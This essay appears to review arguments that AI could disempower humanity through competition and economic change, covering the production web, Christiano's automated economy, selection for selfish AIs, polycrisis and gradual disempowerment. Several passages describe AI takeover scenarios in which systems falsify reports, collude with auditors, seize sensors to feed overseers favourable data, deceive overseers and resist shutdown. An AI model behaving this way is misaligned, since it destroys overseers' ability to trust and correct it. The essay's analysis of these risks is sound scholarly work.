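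He calls the common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Competition keeps the production web going in the same way. If one company refuses to automate, customers move to another, so shutting down or aligning a single company changes little.

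Critch treats this explanation as compatible with those that focus on individual AIs. He thinks it is probably necessary both to give each AI a strong preference against harming people and to make competition less intense. The variants help clarify what it would mean for the process to be robust, but they don't show that it is, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way.

### Whether aligned firms would do this

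Christiano objected in the comments that competition explains why firms would automate and produce a great deal, but not what they would do with the proceeds. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same trade network and invest just as much. He asked at what point a faithful AI chief executive would stop benefiting the shareholders, and why it wouldn't tell the board that everyone was heading for disaster. If the machines could still obtain electricity and new factories, faithful ones could put the same effort into securing oxygen for humans.

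Firms that spend anything on people might lose to firms that reinvest everything, but Christiano thinks this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose the average owner saves 99 percent of her income and one owner saves 95 percent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is smaller if everyone earns the same return. Her own wealth then grows at 95/99 of the average rate, which multiplies it by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and her share falls by 31 percent.

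Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. These meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them.

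Christiano considers this AI simply misaligned. A system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the members really want is a central example of what he hopes alignment research will prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned and competition prevented the correction. If correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it, the board never had a well-aligned system.

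Critch also needed to explain why firms that care only about production would beat firms that produce just as much for the sake of their owners. He suggested that the parts of a company that bargain best with other companies would be fast and simple, would care less about people, and would gradually take over the whole company. Sharing simple aims would also help these parts cooperate across companies. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that American and Chinese widget makers could produce more widgets if they shared their methods freely, but an American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them. Competition would therefore favour the firm that made money for its owners. Critch didn't provide an example that met this objection.

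Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in. He put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk, unless AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could act. Critch was less optimistic. His personal estimate was at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

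Christiano's argument about the story as Critch wrote it is stronger than Critch's. Competition alone doesn't explain why a firm would stop serving its owners, and the story is much more plausible if the AIs in it have acquired aims of their own.

Loyal AIs can still do harm together. Suppose a hundred automated farms draw water from the same underground reserve, and each AI serves a different owner. Pumping one more tank earns a farm $100 and does $200 of damage, spread evenly over all hundred farms. The farm that pumps it bears only $2 of the damage, so a loyal AI that looks only at its own owner's accounts will keep pumping. Every owner ends up poorer, although no AI has disobeyed anyone. The AIs could explain the problem and draft an agreement to limit pumping, but the owners would still have to accept it.

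Critch is therefore right that aligning each firm doesn't remove the need for agreements between firms. But he hasn't shown that people with honest advisers would fail to reach an agreement if the alternative were extinction. Christiano's argument is also incomplete, because he gives reasons to think shareholders would be protected but says little about people who own no shares.

### Christiano's automated economy

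Critch's post reminded Christiano of a story he had written some months earlier about an automated economy, and he published it in April 2021. The story develops his 2019 account of AIs that pursue measurable targets, but in this version society responds unusually well.

AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. As in his talk on takeover, people no longer understand the work and judge it by results, such as whether investors get paid and whether American cities survive in war games. At first there are scandals. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it are reassuring.

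People fix each of these problems by training the systems on corrected accounts, penalising fraud that comes to light later, and adding cameras and satellites. When criminals begin using drones to kidnap and extort, governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable, and the attacks stop. Life gets better in every way people can measure.

In one scenario, the economy becomes too complicated for anyone to follow. AI watchdogs can produce frightening or comforting reports, depending on how people trained them, and nobody can tell which reports are true. No country wants to stop deploying AI, because it would become militarily irrelevant if its rivals continued. Eventually, the AI systems seize the sensors and data centres and permanently feed them favourable data. They stop or kill people who try to intervene.

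The ending resembles Critch's, but Christiano insisted that every machine in his story is misaligned. Each one looks for plans whose results people will approve of afterwards, whether or not people actually get what they want. Companies pay their shareholders and treaties seem to work until the monitoring breaks down. Competition puts anyone who stops at a disadvantage, even though continuing is fatal because of the machines' aims.

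People in the story also try the remedy that Critch favours. They build institutions, audit the auditors and cooperate across borders, which protects them for a while. If Christiano is right, less competition would give people more time to work out how to align the machines but wouldn't align them.

He didn't offer the story as his main forecast. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. He also thought it likely that things could go wrong in a messier way, with AIs committing fraud everywhere and society failing to stop them much earlier.

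### Sorting risks by responsibility

Two years later, Critch revised the production web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. The first distinction is whether a single group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If one is, the harm is classified further by what that group expected and intended.

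| Type of risk | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | The production web |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected little effect on society | A popular chatbot encourages whole groups of friends to leave their jobs |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large benefit | A mediation tool makes governments depend on ever more complicated treaties |
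| Wilful indifference | Creators who accept harm as a side effect | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intend harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponisation | Governments that intend harm | War |

Critch and Russell place the 2010 stock market "flash crash" in the first row. Interactions between trading algorithms from many companies took more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible.

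Their version of the production web explains more clearly where the wrong objectives come from. The companies' AIs learn by imitating human business leaders, and end up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. This partly answers Christiano's question about why firms would stop serving shareholders, since managers have never wanted exactly what shareholders want. It does so by adding an alignment failure to the story. The ending is also less certain. In the best case, people shut the companies down and endure decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies and may lose, or die before they can organise a defence.

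The scheme is most useful for deciding who should monitor for harm. An auditor inspecting one company in the production web might find nothing illegal. Critch and Russell therefore want an institution that monitors the behaviour of algorithms across the whole economy and checks whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. They compare regulating algorithms to regulating food and drugs.

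However, a classification that covers every harm doesn't show how likely any of them is. Critch and Russell admit that a complete classification can be useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that their classification does not explicitly consider omnicide, the death of everyone. Their classification also does not separate aligned AI from misaligned AI. Either a misaligned system or one that did what its users asked could cause a disaster in any of the first four rows.

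### Whether markets select for selfish AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition may produce AIs with bad aims. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. The most influential AIs would then probably be selfish.

Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them for different jobs, developers build new systems from old ones, and successful products attract more customers and imitators. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, whose developers copied one another's successful features while the less useful ones disappeared.

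He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also applies the term to AIs that help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand. Both kinds of AI could be doing exactly what their owners asked, so a selfish AI isn't always misaligned in Christiano's sense.

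In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. Later, AIs that deceive their overseers or make themselves difficult to switch off would spread for the same reason, and these AIs would be misaligned in the narrow sense as well.

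How quickly this happens depends on how long each generation lasts. Suppose lawbreaking AIs have a tenth of the market and grow by 12 percent a year, while law-abiding ones grow by 10 percent. The lawbreakers would need about 122 years to reach half the market. If both groups grew at those rates every month instead, the lawbreakers would need about ten years. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually pass in minutes.

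But fines that cost the lawbreakers three percentage points of growth would reverse the result. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, shows why. If systems pass on their traits unchanged, the average level of a trait changes in each generation by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Selfishness spreads if more selfish systems leave more copies, and declines if they leave fewer. Dogs became obedient because people decided which ones would breed.

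The argument therefore depends on who selects the AIs and what they can see. Customers will probably avoid dishonest AIs if they can detect the dishonesty, but may reward them if they can't. Experiments in which competition makes models less honest give some support to Hendrycks's concern. He also expects people to lose their influence over selection as AIs begin to design other AIs, though he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives this.

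If Hendrycks is right, aligning some AIs isn't enough, because AIs with fewer ethical constraints will displace them. This supports Critch's emphasis on competition, but it also fits Christiano's objection, because competition would lead to catastrophe by filling the economy with misaligned AIs.

### An economy with the wrong goal

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) belong to the post-growth school, whose members think that rich countries should stop pursuing growth in GDP and aim for human wellbeing, social equity and environmental sustainability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they apply the word "alignment" to the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues do. They think people can't expect AI to serve post-growth goals if they develop it in an economy that doesn't.

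Part of their argument would hold even if every AI were obedient. They describe the rebound effect, in which people who make a factory more efficient use the savings to produce and consume more. If AI caused explosive growth, the extra production could outweigh any gain in efficiency and do catastrophic damage to the environment. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames this on capitalism rather than AI.

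O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, shared governance of AI, and a preference for tools over systems that act on their own. They also propose replacing optimisation with satisficing, or aiming for a good enough result instead of the highest possible score. Satisficing could apply to an economy or to an AI, but if a government stopped maximising GDP, a trading system could still maximise its reward.

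They also write that developing general AI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. This doesn't follow from their criticism of the economy. Developers train systems to write code or answer customers' questions, and a system can help a company grow without pursuing growth for its own sake, just as an employee can. A growth-driven economy might encourage developers to neglect safety, as competition did at Uber, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

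Even an economy with better goals could produce misaligned AI. For example, a mining cooperative that wanted only enough copper for its members could protect the river valley where it mined and still train an AI that learned to falsify its safety reports.

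## Economic shocks that weaken society's defences

In Critch's production web scenario, automated companies kill people directly. Economic disruption could also do harm indirectly, if it left a society too poor or too divided to deal with another danger.

Kasirzadeh describes this possibility in her accumulative hypothesis about existential risk from AI, under which many small disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which does very little on its own. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, under which the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

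The hypotheses also differ in how harm spreads. In one, a superintelligent AI could reach almost every part of society, and nothing would be strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative hypothesis, many separate AI systems each damage one area, and the damage spreads because the areas depend on one another. When a power station fails, for example, its load shifts to other stations, which may then fail too. Society might recover from several such failures but be less able to absorb each new one.

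### From lost jobs to a global blackout

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs have appeared, because AI systems handle their own maintenance and even creative work. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, has fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and trading algorithms react to one another so quickly that they make markets less stable.

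Other harms build up at the same time. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories engineer pathogens, and people censor themselves because they expect the government to be watching. These harms leave people less willing to trust one another or their institutions, though they do not end civilisation.

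In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents causes blackouts that bring down already unstable financial markets. The economic losses lead to riots, and disinformation makes order harder to restore. Small errors in AI systems get worse under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

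In this sequence, the collapse of markets turns a blackout into an economic crisis, while the role of job losses is much less clear. They presumably make people poorer and angrier beforehand, but events could unfold in the same order if everyone still had a job. For job losses to matter, the scenario would need a step that depends on them, such as a government losing its payroll tax income and being unable to afford spare equipment for the grid. A misaligned AI isn't necessary either, because people could carry out the cyberattack with obedient software.

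One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but not that it is permanent. Connections can also help recovery, since a country that still has electricity can send generators to one that doesn't. Kasirzadeh explains in detail how a crisis could worsen, but says much less about why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

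Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. People in it riot, but they don't organise to change what is happening. He argues that unions, political movements and governments would probably respond long before 2040, and that their responses could slow AI down or send events in a different direction. This is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken gradually. But she doesn't show that it would weaken faster than people could respond. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict, just as customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

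### Harms that make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) looked more closely at how one harm could worsen another. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the result will be bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

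Harms may interact because some of them reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality could do this by creating a group of ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it. If ordinary people have also lost out, the group can win popular support, and the government may face years of unrest or an attempted coup. Bales takes this pattern from the work of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Wealth can also keep influential people from noticing a problem. For example, the closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.

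Responding to a crisis also uses up staff and money. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity for anything else. Disinformation makes a response harder, because people who disagree about the problem will struggle to agree on what to do.

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. A small group might gain lasting control over everyone else, people might hand most decisions to AIs that compete for narrow interests or pursue proxy goals, or a power-seeking AI might take over. A polycrisis would make takeover easier because AIs might already hold a good deal of power, and a divided society would be slower to notice and stop an attempt.

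He says the model shows only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He compares this to NASA's practice of examining how a space mission could fail. He also deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside offsetting benefits, such as better cyber defence. His argument can therefore identify a danger but not measure its size.

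The model also assumes that AI changes society slowly enough for people to keep up. Inequality usually takes years to weaken a government. If Christiano is right that a takeover might happen about a year after things start going badly wrong, economic decline would have little time to weaken governments first.

### Whether unemployment is the larger danger

An analyst with a background in finance made the bolder argument that falling labour participation (a smaller share of working-age people having or seeking a job) is more likely than AI takeover to cause mass suffering. The analyst was addressing alignment researchers and thought they paid the subject too little attention. The analyst estimated a 30 to 50 percent chance that advanced AI causes sustained unemployment of 20 percent or more within 20 years. The analyst considered an acute catastrophe that killed hundreds of thousands or millions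 of people about a tenth as likely, and extinction about a tenth as likely as that.

The expected death toll comes from research by Harvey Brenner, who told a US congressional committee in 1979 that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased US deaths by about 2 percent. That is roughly 40,000 extra deaths a year, from causes such as heart attacks, suicide and drug use. The analyst concluded that global unemployment above 30 percent could kill over 100 million people if it lasted more than a few years.

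The analyst compared a 50 percent chance of 50 million deaths with a 0.5 percent chance of 5 billion. Both come to 25 million expected deaths, so the analyst thought they deserved at least equal attention. The comparison leaves out whether people recover afterwards, which matters a great deal to anyone who shares Ord's concern with humanity's long-term potential.

A commenter who had worked on forecasts of AI's effect on jobs agreed that researchers overlook the economic risks of aligned AI, but had reservations about the mortality figures. The commenter also doubted that the subject was neglected, since many people had already estimated which jobs AI could replace, but considered those estimates little more than guesses. The commenter said a useful forecast would give a time horizon and distinguish temporary from permanent unemployment. The commenter was much more worried about permanent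 unemployment, and thought it would be easier to give people an income than to replace the role of work in their social lives.

The analyst conceded that there is far more evidence that unemployment kills people than that AI will cause mass unemployment. Laws may protect some jobs, and customers may prefer a human judge or childcare worker even if a machine could do the work.

The mortality estimate also extrapolates far beyond Brenner's result. A relationship between deaths and changes of a few points in unemployment may not hold when unemployment reaches 30 percent. In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs while the economy shrinks. If AI replaced workers while output grew, governments could afford to support them much more generously, although people without work might have less political leverage to demand that support.

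Even if the death toll is right, it supports a claim about suffering, not about existential catastrophe. The analyst connects the two by arguing that a country in a depression would have less money for alignment research and weaker institutions to respond to a dangerous AI. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes a similar connection to the accumulative hypothesis, arguing that declining shared prosperity could increase polarisation and help set off a catastrophe.

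### Financial crises that nobody intends

AI could also weaken society through the financial system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty investment funds use trading models trained on similar data. Each model sells shares if the market falls by 3 percent in a day, and each fund's sales push prices down by another 0.2 percentage points. One fund selling alone does little harm, but if all twenty sell at once, the fall grows from 3 percent to 7 percent, which may force funds that have borrowed money to sell as well. Prices could collapse before anyone has decided whether to halt trading, even though every model is working as intended to limit its owner's losses.

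The Bank of England said in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI could make markets more efficient, but that advanced trading strategies could also lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. In June 2026, its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, repeated the concern about similar responses. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she added that it would probably be unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything an AI agent does.

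So far, the evidence concerns the conditions for such a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks risks are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as financial firms use more advanced AI (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The committee also concluded that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that threatened the whole system, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*. The same article reports that the top three cloud providers account for 73 percent of financial firms' AI infrastructure.

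Because of that concentration, a failure at one supplier could affect many firms at once. Their models wouldn't necessarily make the same trades, since two funds can rent computers from the same company and bet against each other. The Bank of England is using simulations to study whether AI systems would "herd", or all trade in the same direction, as Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Simulations could show how a crash might develop, but its likelihood would still depend on whether real trading systems behave like the simulated ones.

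Investment in AI is a separate source of financial risk. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote to G20 finance ministers that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), his reasons included stretched valuations, particularly those linked to AI, and increasing leverage in equity markets. Investors could cause such a fall by losing confidence in AI companies, even if no AI system did anything wrong.

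After its June 2026 meeting, the Financial Stability Board (2026) reported particular concern that a combination of shocks could trigger multiple vulnerabilities at once, which is close to what Bales has in mind. But the recent record is fairly encouraging. In a speech summarised by investingLive (2026), Breeden said that the financial system had withstood a pandemic, wars and energy crises over the previous six years. She largely credited reforms after the 2008 crisis that made banks hold more capital, though she warned that risk had since moved to less regulated parts of the system. The reforms are an example of the corrective response that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios.

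### How to count a risk factor

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which Kasirzadeh quotes as typical of the conventional view. Her scenario still fits this description, because an irreversible collapse would be a decisive event even if its causes had built up over decades. But under this description, job losses, blackouts and market crashes don't count as an existential catastrophe merely because they add up to something terrible.

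A recoverable crisis can still contribute to existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance that a catastrophe happens from the chance that it becomes permanent:

existential risk from catastrophes = p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss after one. If a worldwide economic collapse had a 20 percent chance of happening and people had a 99 percent chance of recovering from it, the existential risk would be 0.2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a disaster can be quite likely and still add little existential risk.

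Economic disruption can also make a different catastrophe more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that severe disruption has a 30 percent chance of occurring and would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 1 percent to 4 percent.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe disruption | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
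| Severe disruption | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 1.9% |

If severe disruption were impossible, the risk would be 1 percent instead of 1.9 percent, so disruption adds 0.9 percentage points. The second row shows 1.2 points, but 0.3 of those would remain without disruption.

The result depends heavily on how much disruption raises the chance of catastrophe. If disruption raised it only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, a 30 percent chance of disruption would add just 0.03 percentage points to the overall risk. The analyst's estimate of 30 to 50 percent for mass unemployment is therefore little help in estimating the added risk. The size of the increase matters at least as much, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales estimates it.

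The effect would also be hard to measure. Rapid progress in AI could cause both mass unemployment and a takeover, so takeovers could be more common when unemployment was high even if unemployment didn't make them more likely. If rapid progress accounted for two of the three extra points in the example, preventing the job losses would reduce the total risk by only 0.3 points.

Disruption might make catastrophe less likely. If people who had lost their jobs persuaded governments to slow AI development, and this cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the disruption would lower total risk by 0.15 percentage points. Bales accepts that a polycrisis could make people warier of AI, but doubts that this would make up for society's reduced ability to respond.

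An estimate of the risk from unaligned AI may already include the extra 0.9 points. If disruption is dangerous because it leaves governments less able to stop a power-seeking system, the points are part of the risk of AI takeover, and solving intent alignment would remove them even if millions of people were still out of work. But solving intent alignment would not remove them if the danger is that a weakened government enters a nuclear war by accident.

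## Loss of bargaining power when human work is not needed

Automation could also reduce people's power without causing a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI did almost all work well, the economy grew, and no system lied to its owner or resisted being switched off. Their reason is that companies and governments look after people partly out of need. They make six claims.

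1. Large societal systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
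4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. For example, a company that gets rich through automation can lobby against laws that would slow automation down.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

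In their first claim, Kulveit and colleagues say only that something stops present societies from becoming much worse, not that these societies are just. Most of the dispute is about the sixth claim, especially whether everyone would lose power or only most people.

### How people steer an economy

People deliberately steer the economy when they strike, boycott a company, buy products that match their values or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. AI would weaken each of these methods. A tobacco company that struggled to recruit good chemists could use AI chemists instead, and strikers would have little leverage if AI could do their work.

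Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without trying matters more. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A woman who buys a coffee on her way to the office influences what other people do without meaning to. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas plan their work around customers like her because she has money, and she has money because her employer needs her. If the employer stops needing her, the café loses a customer and the farmers have a little less reason to grow coffee.

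An employer's need for workers has never guaranteed decent treatment. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, and used violence to stop them leaving. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues also make a weaker claim that is compatible with this. They argue that even the worst past societies relied on human beings, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated society might be able to neglect those needs without collapsing.

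### Four pressures to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push firms towards AI. The most familiar is competition, which also drives Critch's production web. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* illustrates competition with a hammer manufacturer whose boss wants to keep the workers, but has to automate or close once a competitor uses robots to make cheaper hammers.

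AI is also much easier to scale up than human labour. A hospital may have to wait years for a new surgeon to be trained, while a firm can copy an AI accountant for the cost of the computing power. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms that rely on AI.

Regulation widens the gap. Employers have to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions and follow safety rules, but few comparable costs apply to AI. Governments could change this, for example by taxing the tokens (units of text) that AI systems process.

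The fourth pressure begins before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to translate contracts in five years has little reason to learn to do it, and a law firm has little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of translators makes automation more attractive, even if the software is worse than expected. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills when AI agents use those skills for them, and may then be unable to step in when something goes wrong. She recommends "strategic friction", meaning points in a process where a person has to take part.

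These are good reasons to expect firms to automate if AI can do the work, though whether wages would collapse is a separate question. They are weaker reasons to expect the firms' owners to lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, points out that competition doesn't require AIs to own anything. Christiano similarly argued that a fully automated firm could still serve its shareholders.

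However, owners might lose money by exercising their control. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI, after which the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. The board would still have the legal right to change direction but would have a strong financial reason not to.

### Rich but marginal, or unable to buy food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but lose influence. Suppose, for illustration, that people receive $80 of every $100 the economy produces, and that the economy then grows a hundredfold while their income grows tenfold. They would be ten times richer, but their share would have fallen from 80 percent to 8 percent. Their money might come from stocks or government payments, and official statistics would look excellent. But most economic activity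 might go into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's standard of living falls.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by standard measures. One cause could be competition for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a family's income rises from $50,000 to $500,000 a year. If demand from data centres for land and electricity raises the yearly cost of the family's food, heating and housing from $25,000 to $600,000, the family can no longer support itself.

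Suppliers might also stop serving people because other customers were more profitable. This could happen unevenly, with entertainment nearly free but fresh food hard to find. Finally, markets might become too fast and complicated for people to regulate or make informed decisions in. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

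In 2024, Andrew Critch, who proposed the production web, gave a personal estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040.

Relative disempowerment would become absolute only if AIs controlled the spending that drove up prices, either because they owned property or because they spent their owners' money against their owners' interests. Prices in the example rise as they do for housing in many cities, where rich buyers already outbid poor ones. If people own the data centres, then some people are outbidding others, and the result is extreme inequality, but not everyone goes hungry. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AIs might effectively own themselves, but they say little about how AIs would come to own most of the economy.

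### Whether owners would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* focuses on this gap. It argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition between cheap copies could keep their pay near subsistence, as with Hanson's emulations, and leave them little to save. If they still earned a lot, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. The paper therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among a small number of people rather than pass entirely to AIs.

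Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it sounds. During rapid technological change, it is hard to know what to own. England's landed aristocrats were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights and taxes also depend on the state enforcing them, so the argument assumes that the state will keep serving people.

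The critic answered that AI advisers could choose investments for their owners, and that property already depends on the state. A defender of Kulveit's position pointed out that wages provide a second protection, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

The defender also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with good advice. Another commenter replied that such rules would restrict AIs at least as much as people, and would mainly benefit the few people allowed to invest, which would again concentrate power.

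Kulveit also argued that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has little say over how it is spent. A reader objected that British monarchs didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to others. On this reading, the history is closer to an AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest.

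The critic has the better case about people who own a lot of capital. Kulveit's examples show how particular owners can lose their position, but the aristocrats in them lost power to other people. Kulveit's reply is stronger for everyone else, because someone with no shares would depend on a government's willingness to tax shareholders.

### Governments that can do without their citizens

Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped produce public education and wider political rights, because competing states needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Kulveit told CBS News that states that don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic.

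Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on people's work. A month-long general strike would cost it nearly 7 percent of its yearly revenue. Twenty years later, it raises $200 billion a year, almost all of it from AI companies and only $12 billion from taxes on people's work. The same strike would then cost it half a percent of its yearly revenue.

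People could still vote, and a government with that much money could easily afford to support them. But they would then depend on its payments to eat, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens' main safeguard would be their control of the government, which would have less reason to respect that control than before.

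Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. An automated army that reliably obeyed the government would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let the government stop protests before they began.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares the possible effects of AI to the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to develop poor institutions and high inequality. Rulers who get their money from these resources have little reason to invest in schools. If AI produced most wealth, companies and governments everywhere might have similarly little reason to invest in people. A universal basic income wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the government would have little to lose by cutting it.

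In this argument, the losers are mainly ordinary citizens, while business owners and senior officials could remain very powerful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds this version of the argument convincing, and notes that nobody would need to plan a seizure of power because elites could let competition take its course.

### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the comparison with oil, citing research on rentier states, which are funded largely by outside income such as oil revenue. Rulers who don't need to tax their citizens can depend on them less and use that income to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite.

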